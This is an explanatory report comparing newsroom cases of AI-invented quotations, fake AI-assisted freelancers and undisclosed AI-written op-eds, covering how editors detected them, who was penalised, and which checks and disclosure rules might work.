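Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, used AI to compile the list and accepted full blame for not checking the results. King Features, a syndicator owned by Hearst, sold the supplement to newspapers, and the Philadelphia Inquirer also carried it. The Sun-Times inserted it without a newsroom review and without telling readers that it came from outside. The paper's first public response accurately stressed that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the section, but subscribers could not have known that from the page.

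King Features stopped working with Buscaglia, saying he had broken its AI policy. The Sun-Times removed the supplement from its digital edition and did not charge subscribers for that day's premium section. It also promised to label syndicated material and hold it to the newsroom's standards. Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, later wrote that people had made the decisions at every stage. Of the five responses, only hers blames anyone besides the writer.

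### The corrections compared

| Outlet | Who found the error | How long it stood | Explanation of AI's role | Who bore the consequence | Change of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | Shambaugh, the person misquoted | Hours, or two days by TheWrap's dating | An AI tool generated the quotations | Edwards lost his job | No AI for extracting or summarising attributed material |
| New York Times | Apparently a reader | 17 days | AI turned a summary into a quotation | The note faults the reporter; no penalty announced | None announced; a reminder to freelancers |
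| Mediahuis | A journalist working for NRC | Up to five months | Vandermeersch named three tools | Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch | None announced |
| Berlingske | A journalist at Information | Less than a month | The journalist misused an internal AI tool | The paper suspended the journalist for about a month | None announced |
| Chicago Sun-Times | Readers | Two days | A freelancer used AI | The freelancer lost his work with the syndicator | Labels and standards for syndicated material |

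In all five cases, someone other than the outlet's own editors was the first to publicly identify the error. NRC came closest to being an exception, as a sister title of the outlet involved. The sample is skewed, though, because invented quotations don't become scandals if editors delete them before publication or if nobody notices them.

Outlets also differ in how much of an article they leave online. The Times kept its article up, replaced the false words and added a note at the bottom. Ars withdrew its entire article, including anything accurate, and left a note in its place. Mediahuis removed eight of Vandermeersch's articles from the Irish Independent's website and app. If the editors still trust the rest of the piece, a correction like the Times's is more useful to readers who remember the quotation and want to know what Poilievre really said.

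### Is human review enough?

Every one of these outlets had a rule that should have prevented the error. Tom Jensen, Berlingske's editor-in-chief, said that his paper does not let AI write its articles and requires a journalist to work through whatever its tools produce. Gert Ysebaert, the chief executive of Mediahuis, described human oversight as essential. On this view, the errors were published because nobody carried out the review, not because the review failed. This view has some merit, because comparing every quotation with its source would catch every invented quotation and takes no special skill.

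But a newsroom can only adopt a rule that requires review, and people follow rules imperfectly. The number of invented quotations that reach print is roughly

printed = invented × (1 − share checked × share caught when checked)

In a hypothetical newsroom, AI tools put 200 invented quotations into drafts in a year. Reporters check 90% of them and catch 95% of those they check, so 29 still reach readers. Even if reporters caught every invented quotation they checked, 20 would get through unchecked. Reporters check a smaller share when they are ill, on deadline or trusting a tool that has worked before, and by his own account at least two of these applied to Edwards.

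In an earlier case, the technology site CNET began publishing personal-finance explainers drafted by an in-house AI system in November 2022. Readers who clicked on the byline found a notice that an editor had thoroughly edited and fact-checked the text. One explainer claimed that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, but that is the final balance, and the interest is only $300. If an editor did check the article, they missed an error that could be found without an outside source. After the news site Futurism drew attention to the errors in January 2023, CNET audited all 77 articles and corrected 41. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that few needed substantial correction and that many of the problems were minor, such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. CNET paused the project and made the disclosure visible without a click.

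In May 2025 Politiken, another Danish daily, published an AI-generated fact box with false claims about an author's books and prizes. In a correction quoted by Tobitt, the paper admitted that its procedures always require human approval and that staff had not carried this out properly. It linked the errors to tests of new tools based on its archive. But Amalie Kestler, the editor-in-chief, told the trade publication Journalisten that someone had used an open AI tool instead of the archive tool, which, if true, means the correction gave readers the wrong cause.

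A sub-editor can notice a clumsy sentence or a wrong sum, but a fluent false quotation looks like a real one until someone opens the source. Vandermeersch wrote that language models produce "irresistible quotes". Orland's name was also on the Ars story, but Edwards said that his colleague had no part in the error, so evidently nobody checked those quotations a second time. Human review is therefore not a sufficient safeguard when the reviewer only reads the finished article. Reviewing the article against its sources is much more effective, though slower.

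### Who paid for the errors

The known penalties fell on writers. Edwards lost his job, Buscaglia lost a client, and the Berlingske journalist and Vandermeersch were suspended. None of the outlets announced a penalty for an editor who had handled the copy. Vandermeersch's case fits this pattern less well, since he was a former chief executive and published much of the material in his own newsletter.

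In their replies, the editors mostly described a person breaking a sound rule. Fisher wrote that the rule at Ars "is not optional, and it was not followed here". Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) reports in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater* that Jensen said the Berlingske journalist had plainly broken both of the paper's requirements, but conceded that denying the damage to the paper's credibility would be self-deception. The Times gave CJR no comment beyond its note. It emailed freelancers a reminder of its AI rules, although a staff bureau chief had made the Poilievre error. The reminder may have had more to do with a book review published in January, in which a freelancer's AI tool had inserted material from the Guardian. The Times ended its relationship with that reviewer.

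Holding writers responsible is defensible, because only Edwards knew that the text in his notes had passed through ChatGPT, and an editor reading the draft had no obvious reason to suspect it. But severe penalties can backfire. Vandermeersch kept quiet about errors he had already found, and a reporter who expects to be fired for one mistake has a stronger reason to do the same.

Berlingske's response was more measured. An outside consultant reviewed the journalist's other articles from that year and found no further errors from breaches of the AI rules, though four articles had small mistakes unrelated to AI. The journalist could then return to work, according to Greger (2026), in *Berlingske-journalist får komme tilbake på jobb*. But the review covered one employee's articles, not the newspaper's tool, which had invented the experts. The error would probably not have happened if the tool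 refused to summarise when no source article was attached, and a reporter can't add that safeguard alone.

Some critics blame management more directly. Harrison Dupré notes that many media executives are pressing staff to find uses for AI while clear ethical guidelines are still lacking. The columnist Fintan O'Toole, whom CJR quotes, speculated that Vandermeersch's interest in responsible AI was really a search for ways to cut jobs. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) gives the criticism of management somewhat firmer support, citing current and former employees who describe a reluctance to invest in original reporting during his time in charge.

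Mediahuis has also experimented with AI agents that write, edit, fact-check and legally vet routine news, with a human checking each finished story, according to Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting*. The company wants to free its 2,000 journalists for more distinctive work. The person checking a story may not have done any of the reporting, and can catch an invented quotation only by going back to the source. That person would presumably also be blamed for missing it.

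## Margaux Blanchard and other invented freelancers

From April 2025, at least six British and American publications ran articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, whom nobody has been able to identify. In the cases above, by contrast, the outlets knew who had made the mistake and could question or dismiss that person.

### The Blanchard articles

Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, lists articles published under Blanchard's name. In April, Business Insider published two first-person essays, about working remotely as a parent and having a first child at 45. SFGate, a Californian site, ran a feature on Disneyland "superfans". In May, Wired published a story about couples who marry inside games such as Minecraft, which Mashable and Fast Company then covered. Cone Magazine, Naked Politics and the free-expression magazine Index on Censorship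 also used Blanchard's work. Most of the articles named people whom Tobitt could not trace. Wired's story cited Jessica Hu, a 34-year-old Chicago officiant known for online weddings, who does not appear to exist.

Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* gives Wired's later explanation. The pitch suited the magazine, and Blanchard answered editing notes promptly. After publication, Blanchard could not supply the details that Wired's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the story through two AI detectors, and both classified it as likely written by a human. Wired decided that the story was an AI fabrication only after staff looked at its details and the head of the research desk investigated.

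Wired admitted that the story had received neither a proper fact-check nor a "top edit", a further edit by a more senior editor. Stories by first-time contributors should generally get both. A fact-checker who tried to reach Jessica Hu would probably have stopped the story.

Wired took down Blanchard's article about two weeks after publication, but told readers only that it did not meet editorial standards. That explanation gave other editors no warning about Blanchard, who kept pitching.

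In early August, Blanchard pitched Jacob Furedi, editor of the reportage publication Dispatch, a story about Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado that had become a secret training ground for death investigators. Furedi could find no such place. Blanchard replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and mentioned public records requests. When Furedi asked to see them, Blanchard ignored the question but quoted a fee of $670. Furedi accused Blanchard of fabrication on 15 August, got no answer and alerted Press Gazette. Business Insider removed Blanchard's two essays within two and a half hours of Tobitt's enquiry.

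Another editor had exposed Blanchard almost by accident. While rejecting a pitch, the editor made up an example of a suitable source, and Blanchard replied with a plan to interview that person.

### Business Insider's 38 essays

The discovery led Business Insider to examine other personal essays and eventually remove 38, according to Tobitt. In a memo reprinted in *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025), editor-in-chief Jamie Heller told staff that the removals followed concerns about the writers' "identity or veracity". On its site, Business Insider told readers only, in a single sentence, that the essays did not meet its standards.

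The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* reviews at least 34 of the deleted articles, the first published a year before Blanchard's. "Nate Giovanni" wrote in December that he had two daughters and a two-year-old son, then in March that he had two sons and a newborn. Another author's photograph of a house near Houston, supposedly bought six years earlier, showed a new building in Dallas. An editor could have caught the contradiction by reading Giovanni's earlier essays, and the misleading photograph with a reverse image search.

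It is less clear that a model wrote these essays, since The Daily Beast's detection software did not flag them as AI-written. Roush (2025), in *Digging into the fake Business Insider bylines*, relays that The Washington Post received denials and contradictory explanations when it contacted the supposed authors. Not every name was invented, as one of them, Onyeka Nwelue, belongs to a writer with published books and a Wikipedia page.

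### Victoria Goldiee

In September 2025, The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, invited pitches about private health care. Victoria Goldiee proposed a story on "membership medicine" and said she had already interviewed several people, including a Toronto doctor, Danielle Martin. The magazine accepted the story. Its executive editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, then began checking, and Martin said she had never heard of Goldiee.

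Hune-Brown wrote to people quoted in Goldiee's published articles. Several designers quoted in Dwell said they had not spoken to Goldiee. Elaine Sutherland, a law professor quoted in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland, could not recall speaking to her, but called the quotation "the sort of thing I might say". The journal's editor said the quotations had raised no suspicion because they were what he would have expected from those people.

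Goldiee agreed to a video call, then switched to audio ten minutes beforehand. She claimed that an assistant had interviewed Martin. About five minutes into the call, Hune-Brown raised the Scottish professor's denial, and Goldiee hung up. The Guardian, Dwell, Outrider and the Scottish journal removed her articles.

Some of Goldiee's work may be genuine. An actor's publicist confirmed that a writer of that name had interviewed the actor for Vogue Philippines, and one essay predates ChatGPT by six months. Hune-Brown believes that she is a real person, probably from Nigeria.

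His detailed account was much more useful to other editors than Wired's brief note. In a follow-up interview published by The Local, he describes an American editor who searched Goldiee's name again while working on a draft of hers and found his article.

### A fake author in Mississippi and a stolen name at Science

The Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news site, published an opinion column about the gig economy on 7 April 2026. Kevin Edwards, who edits the opinion section, noticed nothing odd until the author sent an invoice under a different name. He found that the writer's social media links were dead and the portrait was AI-generated. Other recent submissions turned out to come from fake authors too, and he pulled three columns he had planned to run. He wrote that "the mistake was mine", unlike most of the editors in the quotation scandals.

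On 19 June 2026 the news section of *Science* published an article about heartbeats and the brain by someone posing as Caroline Williams, a real British science journalist whose career anyone could find by searching her name. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, reports that the impostor also emailed scientists Williams had known for years to ask for quotations, and that one of them found the tone confusing.

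The article stayed online for 89 days. In August the impostor pitched Nature, where two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams, became suspicious only after several rounds of email. Nature's Brendan Maher warned Williams, who posted screenshots on LinkedIn. An editor at Science saw the posts, and the magazine removed the article on 16 September. In a note, the magazine explained the impersonation and disclosed that two quotations had come from other writers' stories, but reported no specific errors at that point.

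Some copies remained online after the removal. Cutts found what appeared to be the full text on Reddit and a nearly identical version on Earth.com under another byline. A web crawler could still collect either one.

### Why the fraud pays

A language model can write a pitch in seconds, but the fee for an accepted article stays the same. On 21 January 2026, three editors at The Tyee, a Canadian news site, received nearly identical pitches within three minutes (Krichel, 2026, *Who’s Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?*). A desk head at a British tabloid told City AM of "a blizzard" of AI pitches (*Mass hallucinations*).

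A freelancer's hourly return is roughly

hourly return = fee / (hours per pitch ÷ share of pitches accepted + hours per article)

A high rejection rate may not discourage scammers, as a hypothetical example shows. Business Insider reportedly pays $230 an article, and the other numbers here are invented. At that fee, a scammer who spends five minutes on each pitch, places one in 100 and needs four hours to generate the article and answer emails would earn about $19 an hour. An honest reporter who spends two hours on each pitch, places one in four and needs 30 hours for the reporting and writing would earn about $6 an hour. Even if better checks cut the scammer's success rate to one in 200, the scammer would still earn about $11 an hour.

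Some outlets pay much more. Outrider advertises $1,000 an article, and Science paid the false Williams £1,000, which it is trying to recover. Hune-Brown points out that a per-word rate that is poor in America can be decent money in a country with lower living costs.

Working by email also helps impostors, because it hides who is writing and gives them time to generate each reply. John Travis, the managing news editor at Science, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* that his team and the sources for the impostor's article had communicated with the impostor only by email.

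Money may not be the motive in every case. The Ottawa Citizen published three unpaid opinion pieces by "Daniel Robson", an apparently invented author whose work elsewhere defended the Moroccan state. Others may want bylines for a portfolio, and nobody has established the motive behind the Blanchard articles.

### What each check can catch

False identities, false sources and machine-written prose often appear together, but an editor has to check for them separately. A writer with a valid passport can invent interviewees. The false Williams corresponded with real scientists, so calling them might only have confirmed that "Caroline" had been in touch. An honest reporter might use a model to write up real interviews in a second language, which could break an outlet's AI policy without making the story inaccurate.

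| Check | Can catch | Can miss | Cost to honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or video call | Writers who don't know their own story | Well-prepared impostors | Low, unless they have a poor connection or live in a distant time zone |
| Meeting in person | Most invented identities | Invented sources | Excludes most writers abroad |
| Contacting sources | Invented people and interviews | Impostors who used real sources; essays without sources | Low if they kept contact details, higher with confidential sources |
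| Matching payment details | Payee names that differ from the byline | Unpaid contributors; impostors with convincing details | Awkward for people with pen names or limited access to banking |
| AI detector | Much machine-written prose | Some AI text; false facts in human prose | Possible false accusations |
| Using only known writers | Most strangers with false credentials | Fabrication by trusted writers | Excludes them |

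Calls work best when the editor asks about the reporting. Tom Zeller Jr., who runs the science magazine Undark, writes in Columbia Journalism Review about an elaborate pitch on a Vietnam War recruitment scheme. The author avoided video but eventually agreed to speak. She turned out to be a young woman, perhaps a child, who said she was in Pakistan, and she did not know the material in her own pitch. The man on The Tyee's video call showed his face but told Krichel that he had no plans to speak to sources.

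A video interview is weak evidence of identity if the editor has never seen the real person. The Markup (2026) interviewed a job applicant by video, then sent a screenshot to a contact at a publication where he had supposedly worked. The contact said the man in it was not the one they had hired. When an applicant claims to be an established journalist, an editor can check more easily by writing to an address on that journalist's own website. This would probably have exposed the false Williams and the person who used a similar address to impersonate the finance writer Ruth Jackson-Kirby at Finance Buzz.

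The Ottawa Citizen adopted the strictest checks. According to Tobitt, its new opinion contributors must live in Ottawa or spend time there often, meet a staff journalist and pose for a photograph. These requirements are reasonable for a local opinion page but unworkable for a magazine that wants reporting from abroad.

Contacting sources takes editors longer, but it is fairer to writers because it tests their work rather than where they live. Editors should find the contact details themselves, because writers challenged by The Grind, a Toronto magazine, supplied fake phone numbers and addresses for their supposed interviewees. Krichel reports that The Local now gets annotated drafts from all its freelancers, which makes claims easier to trace.

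Both Wired and the Mississippi Free Press noticed payment problems only after publication, because that is when they handled payment. Editors would see the same warning earlier if they collected payment details when commissioning an article. They would still need to ask before rejecting anyone, since an honest freelancer abroad may also prefer PayPal.

Detectors have a mixed record. Two did not flag Blanchard's Wired story, while Pangram flagged the pitch and first draft from the false Williams after publication. Jimmy Thomson, editor-in-chief of Canada's National Observer, ran a suspicious draft through five detectors, which rated 80% of it likely to be AI-generated, and he dropped the story. The draft also had no characters, no news hook and only unnamed sources, which were good reasons to reject it anyway. When a detector flags a draft, editors have reason to ask the writer for notes and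 recordings.

Previous bylines can mislead editors. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, accepted an article from Robson partly because other Canadian outlets had published him. Its editor, Les Perreaux, called this a "trust cascade" in which "publication itself becomes a credential". One editor who had turned Blanchard down told Press Gazette that he might have been fooled if he had seen the later bylines.

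### The cost to newcomers

When Krichel spoke to them, neither Thomson nor Hune-Brown had put out another open call for pitches since being deceived, and both were relying on writers they knew. Hune-Brown built his own career by pitching editors who had never heard of him, and The Local's mandate includes finding new writers from underrepresented communities. He now has coffee with young writers before they pitch, which helps people in Toronto. He also sees a writer living in a different country from the story as a warning sign. That may be sensible for a local magazine, but it counts against an honest foreign correspondent before anyone has read the work.

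It is hard to say how many newcomers have lost work this way. The 45 freelancers and editors who answered a Reuters Institute call-out disagreed about whether AI had reduced freelance work. Marina Adami, who conducted the study, warned that growing suspicion could create more obstacles for young journalists.

Thomson would like a portal, perhaps run by the Canadian Association of Journalists, where writers could prove their identity once and then pitch to many editors. This would make pitching easier for newcomers, and could help writers abroad if it accepted foreign documents. But if Hune-Brown is right that Goldiee is a real person, she might pass an identity check, so editors would still have to call her sources.

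## Undisclosed AI in opinion columns at the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times

Ricardo Hausmann and Stanley Druckenmiller, unlike the invented freelancers, are well-known people who published their own opinions under their own names. In August 2026, both turned out to have used AI to write their columns. The Financial Times put a notice on Hausmann's column, while the Wall Street Journal defended Druckenmiller's and added no label.

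### Two decisions in August 2026

Hausmann, an economist at Harvard's Kennedy School, argued in the FT that President Trump's tariffs had not reduced America's current account deficit. Readers soon complained in the comments that the column was "AI slop", and Pangram, the detector used in the newspaper audit, scored it as 79% AI. On 16 August, three days after publication, the FT added a notice at the top, reproduced in Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article*. The FT said that AI had condensed a longer draft before the newspaper received it, and that its editorial code "specifically prohibits the use of AI in the writing process".

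This disclosure is more precise than most, but it omits which tool Hausmann used and whether he knew the rule. It also simplifies the rule, since the code, as Tobitt quotes it, sets a "default position" against AI-written article text but allows exceptions with approval.

Stanley Druckenmiller is a billionaire investor who once worked alongside Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On Monday 24 August the Journal published his column attacking Bessent's efforts to hold down government bond yields. Pangram scored it as 100% AI, and the next day he confirmed that he had used AI, according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He denied that AI had written the whole column and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He saw no reason why this mattered, saying "My name is on the piece. It's my message," and compared using AI to using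 a calculator for maths.

The score is consistent with what he said. In *Interpreting Pangram*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) warns that people who write with an AI assistant will often score 100% on posts they feel are their own.

Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, defended the column that Tuesday. He judged it by whether it contained the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it. The Journal had known Druckenmiller for years, he said, and "nobody can doubt that his op-ed is his genuine opinion". The paper said Druckenmiller had not violated its policies, and it added no note after he admitted using AI, according to Jewish World Review. Tobitt found no published AI guidelines for Journal contributors. The FT had a written rule, so it could not have defended Hausmann in the same way without setting that rule aside.

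Gigot then wrote a column, which *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes at length. His staff may not use AI to draft anything, because readers need to know that the staff are not "subcontracting our ideas or prose to the amalgamation of a machine". He judges guest contributors differently because they are not professional writers, and many politicians and chief executives already employ speechwriters. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, he also doubted that disclosure would work, asking whether editors would have to question every contributor about how they had used a chatbot.

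Gigot dismissed his critics as "media hall monitors". *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that the critics included the Journal's own newsroom staff and union, who raised concerns about the precedent. The newsroom is separate from the opinion section and has a different AI policy, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026).

### Endorsing an argument or composing its words

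The two papers' decisions imply different ideas of what a byline on an opinion column means. It could mean that the named person endorses the column's argument and takes responsibility for it, or that they wrote the column themselves. Gigot asks guests only to endorse their columns, but he expects his staff to write theirs.

The case for endorsement is that people read a column by Druckenmiller to find out what he thinks about bonds. His record as an investor, unlike his prose style, is a reason to take his argument seriously. Axios found that his intended readers in finance paid more attention to the substance than to the writing.

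The argument for writing a column oneself is that writing is part of working out what one thinks. Rob Tornoe of the Philadelphia Inquirer argues that editors who let contributors write with chatbots also outsource the thinking they wanted from them (Tornoe, in *AI-generated cartoons and columns expose why newsrooms need stronger standards and transparency*). Someone who has to explain in their own words why higher bond yields would be harmless may find a gap in the argument that they would more easily miss when approving a chatbot's fluent paragraph. This seems right for many writers, though an investor with decades of experience may have done the thinking long before opening a chatbot.

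Ghostwriting is the most awkward case for anyone who insists that authors write their own columns, because newspapers have long tolerated it. Kennedy points out in *AI commentaries are an abomination* that staff members or consultants write many op-eds, while the supposed author only talks to the writer and approves the result. Readers usually aren't told. A newspaper that rejects Hausmann's method but accepts a senator's ghostwritten column therefore needs a reason other than that the named author didn't write the text.

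Accuracy is a reason to check a column more carefully when AI wrote it. A ghostwriter can ask the senator what she meant or refuse to include a false claim, whereas a model may make something up to fill a gap, as in the quotation cases. But the senator isn't the writer in either case, and banning only AI favours people who can afford human help.

A person can compose a column without choosing every printed word. If an economist writes a column in Spanish and someone else translates it into English, the claims, their order and the examples are still hers, and readers can learn from a line crediting the translator that someone else chose the English words. A similar line could credit translation software.

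The case of Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, is less clear. Pangram scored his August column in the Washington Post, about AI cheating at universities, as 100% AI. In *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) quotes him as saying that the essay came from his own thinking and that he used ChatGPT to check grammar and "refine a few arguments". Schnell, who comes from Venezuela, also cited evidence that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. Grammar help is close to translation, but a model that refines an argument may change what the author claims.

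### Cath Ellis and the notes turned into prose

In June 2026 the Sydney Morning Herald removed an opinion piece by Cath Ellis, the pro vice-chancellor for quality and integrity at Western Sydney University. The piece told students, "Don't outsource your thinking". Readers suspected AI use, and The Guardian, a rival publication, ran the text through the AI detector Pangram, which classified it as AI-generated.

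Ellis told the Herald that she had written the piece "with" AI rather than "by" it. According to Information Age, a technology publication, she had the idea on public transport and used Microsoft's Copilot to structure it. Her university said that she had uploaded 40,000 words of her own material, and that the model's summary of them became the basis of the early drafts. The university called her use of AI "sophisticated and appropriate".

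If endorsing an article is enough to make someone its author, Ellis is clearly the author. She had worked on the subject for more than a decade, and the model drew on her own writing. But she said that AI spared her from spending time "writing sentences from scratch", which is hard to reconcile with having composed the article. Even if all the ideas were hers, the model would have helped select which of them, out of 40,000 words, went into a short column.

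Ellis's defence depends on separating thinking from writing. The distinction is reasonable, but a student who uploaded a term's notes and handed in Copilot's essay could make the same one. Plagiarism Today's *When AI Policies Collide* (2026) argues that the column could have made a strong point about using AI without giving up one's own knowledge if Ellis had told readers how she wrote it.

Ellis said she hadn't known about the Herald's rule and would not have submitted the piece if she had. The paper's owner, Nine, lets writers use AI for research and ideas but not to write stories for publication. Plagiarism Today says Ellis and the university should have checked, but that the paper should also make its policy clearer to guest writers.

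### Crikey and light editing

In 2024, the Australian news site Crikey announced a ban on AI-generated news, calling such articles "unhuman slop" (UTS, 2024). In March 2026 it removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister.

Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, check spelling, suggest subheadings and sometimes find better phrasing. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had complained publicly, thought AI had written much of the article. Crikey didn't have to decide who was right, because its guidelines prohibited even the use Tarnawsky admitted. If her account is accurate, she wrote the articles by any ordinary standard, and Crikey removed them only because of its guidelines. Sophie Black, the editor-in-chief, acknowledged that Crikey should have sent Tarnawsky the guidelines beforehand.

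The Saturday Paper left another of Tarnawsky's articles online with a note that she had made limited use of ChatGPT "for research and as a thesaurus", which the paper's publisher does not allow. Its readers, unlike Crikey's, can still read her argument and decide how much the AI use matters.

### The weakness in the Journal's test

If endorsement were the only test, Druckenmiller, Hausmann, Ellis and Tarnawsky would all pass, since they evidently believed what they published. Gigot's test sounds stricter because it requires an *original* argument. To apply it, an editor would need to know which points came from the chatbot. Druckenmiller rejected many of the AI's suggestions, so he presumably accepted others, which could have ranged from word choices to new arguments. To find out, Gigot would have to ask the kind of question he considers impractical.

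He relied on Druckenmiller's reputation instead. That may be good enough for a famous investor writing about bonds, but an unknown contributor who used AI in the same way could not point to a long relationship with the paper. Reputation also did not protect Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, former editor-in-chief of the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel. The paper deleted several of his articles after he admitted composing opinion pieces with AI, according to DW. Casdorff said he should have made the AI use clear.

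A newspaper can accept AI-assisted prose and still tell readers about it. The Journal could have kept Druckenmiller's column, defended his right to make the argument and added one sentence saying that AI had helped draft the column. The FT's notice was only two sentences long. Hausmann had a longer draft before AI condensed it, so he seems to have at least as good a claim to his words as Druckenmiller. Only Hausmann's readers got an explanation, however.

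### Rules for outside contributors

After Gigot's defence, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, contacted opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers. None of those who responded were willing to follow the Journal, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). This account doesn't give the number of replies. It describes answers from five current editors or their papers and from a former editor at a sixth, too few to show that most of the 24 reject AI-written columns. Editors who quietly accept such columns may also have been less likely to reply. A note at the end of the account discloses that AI drafted it and human editors revised it.

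Chris Jones of the Chicago Tribune gave the firmest answer, saying that his paper wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans". The Los Angeles Times allows AI for research but not for generating text, and USA Today allows it only for basic spelling and grammar checks. Helen Jung of The Oregonian was less comfortable with a strict ban. Papers already publish op-eds that communications staff write for officials, so she found it hard to justify stopping ordinary people from polishing their own work with AI. She still would not let a model generate the argument or the draft.

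The rules at the papers with known cases vary just as much.

| Outlet | Rule for guest writers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | No published AI rule | Defended Druckenmiller's column without a label |
| Financial Times | No AI-written text without approval | Put a notice on Hausmann's column |
| Washington Post | Must confirm that they used no AI or editing software | Did not comment on Schnell's column |
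| Sydney Morning Herald | AI for research and ideas only | Removed Ellis's column |
| Crikey | No AI | Removed Tarnawsky's four articles |
| New York Times | No generative AI for drafting, editing or rephrasing | Did not comment on Jonathan Alpert's essay |

The Post's rule is probably too broad to work well. Contributors must confirm that their submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". Read literally, this would exclude anyone who used a spell checker. If most honest writers have to ignore part of the statement to sign it, a signature is weak evidence that a chatbot didn't write the column.

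Editors also struggle to enforce these rules. Megan Schrader of the Denver Post screens submissions with Grammarly's detector, but she is certain the paper has unknowingly published AI-written material.

### Jonathan Alpert's essay

Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist, denies using AI, unlike the writers in the cases above, who all admitted to using it in some way. On 25 November 2026 the New York Times published his essay arguing against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers ran it through Pangram, which flagged more than 70% of the text, and Harrison Dupré got the same result.

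She also tested some of his other work. Pangram attributed more than 90% of the text in several of his 2026 articles to AI, but classified pieces from the 2010s, including one in the Times in 2012, as entirely human-written. As with the ten reporters in the audit, this difference makes a false positive less likely. But he says his style has changed, and he has worked with many editors since. He told Harrison Dupré that he wrote the essay himself and that he sometimes accepts automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. He also said it went through several rounds of revision with Times editors, so some of the wording may not be his.

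Further detector tests are unlikely to settle the matter. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist deBoer (2026), who also denies using AI, found that Pangram labeled a 300-word section of one of his essays entirely AI-written. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram labeled it entirely human-written.

The Times could start with the draft that Alpert submitted, which it presumably still has. If the flagged passages first appeared during editing, the paper should ask its own editors about them. If they were already in the submission, it could ask Alpert for earlier drafts and the version history, which many word processors record. If the history showed the essay growing over several days, with abandoned openings and rearranged paragraphs, it would strongly support him. A single paste of the whole text would look worse, but he might have copied it from another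 document. A writer can also retype a chatbot's answer by hand, so editors should look for revision as well as typing.

A chatbot log containing the flagged sentences would be strong evidence against a writer if someone could show when the exchange took place. An empty log proves little because users can delete conversations or use another account. To test how well a writer knows the argument, editors could also ask why they chose an example or dropped a point from an earlier draft, though someone who had studied a machine-written draft could answer many of these questions.

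Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers collect signed statements about AI use with opinion submissions, according to Everything-PR. A signed statement can't show who wrote the text, but writers who sign one can't say, as Ellis and Tarnawsky could, that nobody had told them the rule. The newspaper would also have clearer grounds to act if the statement proved false. A useful form would ask separately about research, drafting, condensing, rephrasing and spelling, and would state which answers the newspaper will publish.

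Alpert asked whether writers must now document their work in case someone accuses them of using AI. Students already face this problem. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* describes press reports of students who were falsely accused of using AI and had to prove their innocence, some while their grades were withheld. A writer who wrote an essay in good faith may have kept no drafts, and the lack of drafts shouldn't be treated as proof that they used AI. It would be fairer for newspapers to ask contributors to save their drafts when commissioning a piece, and to request them only if serious doubts arise.

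The Times did not respond to Harrison Dupré's request for comment for her 1 December article. Alpert says he was fully aware of the paper's rules for contributors, which it had tightened in May.

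## Cleveland.com's AI desk and what labels do to readers

The Plain Dealer in Cleveland and its website, Cleveland.com, openly used a chatbot to draft local news. Their editor, Chris Quinn, thinks other papers must do the same to survive. Both belong to the Advance chain, whose AI use was above average in the newspaper audit.

### How the rewrite desk works

CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) reports that Quinn advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and hired Joshua Newman in January 2026. The job is named after the rewrite men who once turned reporters' phone calls into finished stories. A Cleveland.com reporter gathers the facts, types up notes and quotations, and sends them to Newman. He uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to draft the article, checks the draft, and returns it to the reporter for a final review.

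Quinn described the arrangement in a February letter to readers, which Kennedy (2026) quotes in *An AI-boosting editor blasts j-schools as being out of touch*. He called the reporters' jobs "100 percent reporting" and promised that editors review everything and that reporters "get the final say". He said the change has freed an extra workday a week for each reporter, and that they spend it meeting sources in person.

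In principle, this is a stronger check than most of those in the quotation scandals, because the reporter who did the interview reads the draft last and can recognise a quotation that nobody gave her. Leila Atassi, the editor who supervises Newman, told CJR that the model does make things up, most often quotations, but that no errors had reached publication. However, Atassi runs the project, and the newsroom may have missed some errors.

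Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, likes the system. According to The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026), she sent the desk her notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers and got back a 600-word article. She says she still outlines each story and decides what the news is. If so, she makes many of the editorial decisions that were left to the model in the Alder Falls example.

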